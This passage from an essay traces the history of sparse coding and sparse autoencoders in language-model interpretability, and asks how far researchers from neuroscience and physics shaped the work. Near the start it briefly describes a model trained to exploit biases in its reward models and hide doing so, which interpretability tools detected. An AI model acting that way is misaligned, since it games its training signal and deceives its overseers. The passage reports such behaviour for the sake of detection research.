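The comparison is weakest for the underlying mechanism. The brain's workspace relies on loops of connections that keep a thought active. A transformer has no such loops when it processes a single token, though it can use earlier tokens, including those it generated. Gurnee and colleagues also found no clearly separate processors like those in the theory, and they take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

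The workspace research also helps explain Lindsey's earlier result. The team identified the 1 per cent of attention heads in the workspace layers that were best at passing J-space content from one token to another. Switching these heads off reduced the model's rate of reporting injected thoughts from 54 per cent to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce it.

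Finally, the team tried the Jacobian lens on a model whose hidden aim was already known, the closest it came to Jonas and Kording's test. Other researchers had trained this model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space at the start of its responses, even on prompts unrelated to those biases. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens missed them in both positions where the Jacobian lens found them. Jonas and Kording's test was harder, because their methods had to explain the chip from scratch, while the team already knew which words to look for.

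## Did the results need these backgrounds, or would machine-learning expertise have been enough?

Machine-learning researchers would probably have brought dictionary learning to language models on their own, though perhaps a little later. Language researchers and computer scientists had been applying the same mathematics to word embeddings since 2015. It is harder to say whether machine-learning researchers could have produced the rest of the research alone, because almost every group that did comparable work also included people from neuroscience, physics or mathematics.

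### Sparse coding of words

A typical word embedding has a few hundred numbers, and none of them has a clear meaning on its own, which makes them about as hard to interpret as polysemantic neurons. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and three colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute, tried to fix this with sparse coding in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015). They minimised nearly the same function as Olshausen and Field, and in one case turned lists of 300 numbers into lists of 3,000, about 91 per cent of them zero.

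They then gave three judges sets of five words, in which four words scored highly on the same number and the fifth did not. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the odd one out is "identity". The judges found the odd word 57 per cent of the time with the original lists and 71 per cent with the sparse ones. Guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time.

A year later, five computer scientists at Princeton took up words with several meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the embedding of such a word is a weighted sum of the embeddings its meanings would have had separately:

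v_tie ≈ α₁ v_clothing + α₂ v_match

Each α is the share of a word's uses that have a given meaning. If "tie" refers to clothing in 300 of 400 uses and to a drawn match in the other 100, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The proof assumes a simple model of how people produce text, in which a word's embedding is, after a fixed linear transformation, an average over the contexts where the word appears. The average for "tie" therefore combines clothing and sporting contexts in proportion to how common they are.

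To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into single invented words, retrained the embeddings and compared the invented words' embeddings with the predicted ones. With 1,000 pairs and a common type of embedding, the average cosine similarity was 0.91. They then used sparse coding to find about 2,000 topics that many words shared.

The Princeton group called the mixture of meanings "linear superposition" six years before Anthropic's toy models. The two ideas differ because a word embedding averages over many separate uses, while a network's activations combine features present at the same moment. But both groups used the same method to separate the mixture. Both cited Olshausen and Field, so the method came partly from neuroscience, but language researchers and computer scientists could use it without a neuroscientist among them.

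In *SPINE* (2017), researchers also tried the autoencoder shortcut on words. They trained a sparse autoencoder on existing word embeddings and used a similar odd-one-out test, with judges recruited online.

The step from words to transformers is weaker evidence that machine-learning expertise alone would have been enough. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen, Bruno Olshausen and the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, a Google language model. They found a direction for "left" in the sense of departing. In the fourth layer, the strength of this direction alone distinguished the verb from other uses with a score of 96.5 out of 100, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Olshausen, a neuroscientist who had helped to develop sparse coding, thus applied it to a transformer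 two years before *Towards Monosemanticity*.

### Conjecture's parallel route

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report prompted by *Toy Models of Superposition*. They made artificial activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and trained a sparse autoencoder on those activations. They were slightly surprised that it recovered the features. It still worked fairly well when its dictionary was eight times larger than necessary, which is useful because nobody knows how many features a real model has.

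They had less success with a small six-layer language model. On the artificial data, they could identify good settings from indirect signs, such as how many units had stopped firing, but these signs were unclear on the language model's activations.

At least two of the three had studied neuroscience, so their work doesn't test whether machine-learning expertise alone would have been enough. Sharkey's 2021 CV lists neuroscience at Cambridge, data analytics at Glasgow and then neural systems at the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich. For his thesis there, he trained a model on natural scenes to see whether its units would synchronise as some cells in the visual cortex do, but they didn't. Millidge's website lists a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience at Edinburgh and then a research post in computational neuroscience at Oxford.

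Sharkey then supervised a project by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), who published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* a few weeks before Anthropic's paper. They mainly studied the residual streams of two open models, the smaller with 70 million weights. In automated tests, their features were easier to interpret than directions from older methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

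They also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should predict "Bob" as the next word. The researchers ran the model on the same sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob, saved the feature strengths, and copied some of them into a run on the original sentence. They needed to copy fewer features than principal components to change the model's predictions by the same amount.

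Anthropic and Conjecture worked in parallel but not independently. Trenton Bricken commented on the Conjecture report and later repeated its result on artificial data. The Conjecture researchers tried the noise method from Bricken's doctoral research, which worked, but the amount of noise needed more careful tuning than the penalty on activity did.

In a later review of the report, Sharkey guessed that it had saved Anthropic's line of research between 0.1 and 4 months, and he had little reason to guess too low. If he is right, Anthropic would soon have settled on sparse autoencoders even without Conjecture. But Anthropic's team already included Bricken, so we can't use the estimate to work out how long a team without anyone like him would have taken.

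### Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Goodfire

OpenAI's main paper on sparse autoencoders looks the most like pure machine learning. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. According to the contribution statement, Leo Gao wrote the training code, including the low-level code for running it across many chips, and did most of the scaling experiments. Gabriel Goh suggested keeping only the strongest features for each token, and Alec Radford suggested adding a constant to the scaling formula to account for error that more computation can't remove.

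None of these tasks obviously needs a physicist or a neuroscientist. But the statement lists tasks, not degrees, so some of the team may have come from another science. OpenAI had previously employed at least one mathematician, Jacob Hilton, on interpretability. According to MATS, he has a doctorate in set theory and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theoretical foundations of the field.

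Because Gao and colleagues started from Anthropic's autoencoder and a scaling procedure that Jack Lindsey and co-workers had published, their results are good evidence of who could improve the method but not of who could have invented it.

Neel Nanda, the mathematician who had worked on Anthropic's 2021 framework, led Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2025. Backgrounds at Goodfire are even more mixed. Sharkey now leads a team there, and a colleague, Michael Pearce, has a doctorate in theoretical physics on evolving populations and ecosystems, according to MATS. Connor Watts, a research fellow who traces circuits at Goodfire, previously spent several years in machine-learning engineering, according to Watts's CV. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, about its work on an open model, Goodfire credits Sharkey's and Cunningham's papers along with Anthropic's.

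People also move between these groups. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Jeff Wu, who managed the core researchers on OpenAI's autoencoder, at Anthropic. Arthur Conmy, who co-authored DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders, is now at Anthropic too, according to MATS's page *Arthur Conmy*. Because of these moves, comparing companies doesn't really compare different kinds of training.

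### What machine-learning expertise added

Conjecture's researchers had the right method in 2022 but could not get clear results from it on a language model. Sharkey later suspected that they had not trained their autoencoders for long enough. They had also divided the penalty on activity by the number of features in the dictionary, so doubling the dictionary would halve the penalty on each feature, when a larger dictionary needs a stronger penalty. Sharkey recalls that a colleague on the Cunningham project spotted the mistake. Anyone who trains neural networks is familiar with problems like these, and people with other backgrounds have to learn to look for them.

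The researchers also feared that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training them. They were becoming more interested in building models without superposition, an approach Anthropic tried and abandoned. Engineers eventually made large dictionaries practical.

OpenAI made further progress on inactive units, which made up 65 per cent of Anthropic's largest dictionary but only 7 per cent of OpenAI's. OpenAI's dictionary was half the size but had more working features, about 15 million. OpenAI's researchers started the encoder and decoder with matching directions, and trained the inactive units to predict whatever the others had failed to reconstruct. They also kept only the strongest features for each token, which removed the need for a sparsity penalty and so stopped the autoencoder from underestimating the features' strengths. Machine-learning researchers had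 published this way of making an autoencoder sparse in 2013, and the *SPINE* team had used a version of it on words.

Gao and colleagues also found a better way to judge the result. Researchers usually compared the loss from reconstructed activations with the loss from setting the activations to zero. Setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it. By that measure, OpenAI's largest autoencoder kept 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's performance. Gao and colleagues instead asked how much computing it would take to train an ordinary model that performed as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction, and found that it was only 10 per cent of the computing used for GPT-4. People who train large models are well placed to think of that comparison.

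Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, have accused the field of neglecting earlier interpretability work in language processing. They are partly right. When Sharkey, Braun and Millidge introduced sparse coding, they cited Olshausen and Field and later mathematical work, but not the studies of word embeddings. Bricken and colleagues did cite such studies in 2023. Reading that literature more closely might have saved some time, but it would not have settled whether an autoencoder recovers the true features, because the true features of a word embedding are unknown.

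But knowing about sparse coding was not enough. Although language researchers had known the method since 2015 and the transformer appeared in 2017, nobody used sparse coding to look for superposition in a transformer's neurons until several years later. Language researchers may have had less reason to. Anthropic and Conjecture wanted to understand how language models work internally because they thought future models could be dangerous, and people don't learn that concern from training in neuroscience or machine learning.

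### How useful are sparse autoencoders?

Since 2025, researchers have found that much simpler methods often work just as well. In a post that year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. As a result of these findings, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

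In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features can't add information. They can only make the information already there easier to use, for example when there are few labelled examples or some labels are wrong. The researchers tested conditions like these and found that the features gave no consistent advantage over ordinary probes.

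The test is a little unfair to sparse autoencoders because they can find features nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe finds only what someone has already labelled. In an Anthropic exercise where teams had to discover a model's hidden aim, those with sparse autoencoders did well, but searching text by meaning also worked well.

There are also doubts about what the features represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that standard quality measures give broadly similar scores to trained transformers and random ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* had already warned of a similar problem, because features from a shuffled model scored higher than real ones on an automated test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data with known features, as Conjecture had, but got a much worse result. Three of four modern designs recovered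 only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though they explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations quite well from the wrong features.

The most direct challenge to Anthropic's circuits work came in January 2026. Aryaman Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that circuits of ordinary neurons can be as small as circuits of autoencoder features. They were at Transluce, a research group, and Stanford. In their main test, a language model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They measured how well a circuit C explains the choice by its faithfulness:

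faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one. M is the whole model, C is the model with every neuron outside the circuit fixed at its average, and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. If m is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit and 0 with every neuron fixed, the faithfulness is 0.95.

Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage because researchers used the output of each MLP layer instead of the activations of its neurons. Each number in that output mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Aryaman Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better estimate of each neuron's importance, which treats attention and other nonlinear steps as fixed. With about 200 neurons, they could reproduce the model's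 behaviour almost perfectly.

They also used the open model Llama 3.1 to repeat Anthropic's study of how a model gets from Dallas to Austin. They found small sets of neurons that mapped a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, because each of its neurons may also respond to unrelated things. The tests also covered only a few simple tasks. But training a dictionary takes a lot of computation, and for these tasks it seems to have been unnecessary. The researchers found this largely by checking a comparison that others had set up badly, and checking comparisons is a basic skill in machine learning. They also relied on Anthropic's example, and their way of holding steps fixed resembles Anthropic's.

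In late 2025 DeepMind's team went further and gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models. Its paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to choose a measurable task related to safety, start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and design something new only if these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported this with an example from Anthropic, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods for studying whether Claude detected that it was being tested. So machine-learning specialists aren't the only ones who prefer simple methods.

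### What outside training may have added

The best argument for outside training is that it affected which problems people chose and where they looked for solutions. Before joining Conjecture, for example, Sharkey had a grant to review how scientists analyse both artificial and biological agents, in order to find tools for monitoring AI. He also wrote a 12-part introduction to systems neuroscience for AI researchers. Someone with those interests would naturally think of sparse coding when reading about superposition. But the grant was for AI safety, so his choice of problem probably owed at least as much to safety as to neuroscience.

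The argument from theory is weaker. The Princeton computer scientists proved a theorem about superposition in word embeddings without any physicists, and people outside Anthropic's team did much of the harder mathematics of the toy models. AI companies still value mathematicians, though. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal, left a professorship in 2026 to join OpenAI's safety team, and discussed the decision on mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026). His move suggests OpenAI expects mathematics to be useful for safety, but it is too early to see results.

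A neuroscientist or physicist may be more inclined to test a method on a system with a known answer, as Conjecture did with its artificial data. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did the same when they tested neuroscience's methods on a microchip. Machine-learning researchers have a comparable habit of testing a new method against the strongest simple alternative.

Neither habit is specific to one profession, and people with the right training don't always use it. The physicist Max Tegmark and the mathematician Nanda co-authored Kantamneni's study. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly misled them. The advantage disappeared when they tried harder to find a good alternative.

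Scientists from older fields may also be more willing to study something before they know what it is for. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. This is a fair objection to judging all research by its performance on current tasks. But the same argument could be used to defend unsuccessful research, and the reader chose Newton and Darwin already knowing that they had succeeded. DeepMind's advice allows researchers to follow their curiosity, as long as they set a time limit and test what they find on a practical task.

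### Would failure count against the people or the method?

If sparse autoencoders turn out to be of little use, that would count mainly against the method and the assumption behind it. Olshausen and Field's formula is designed to find a sparse description of the data, and nobody has shown that a language model computes with the parts of that description. In his review of the Conjecture report, Sharkey wrote that the autoencoders were probably finding separable directions, not necessarily the ones the network uses.

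The problems with sparse autoencoders would count against the researchers from other sciences only if their training had made them quicker to believe in the method or slower to give it up. There is little sign of either. OpenAI also put a great deal of work into sparse autoencoders, as did DeepMind before its tests went badly. Bricken and colleagues, several of whom came from other sciences, published the test on a shuffled model that exposed a weakness in their own evidence. By 2026 Anthropic was using a different tool, the Jacobian lens, for its work on a global workspace.

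Sharkey has also largely moved on from dictionary learning. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, his team responded to its problems by developing an alternative, parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. He still calls this kind of research "digital neuroscience".
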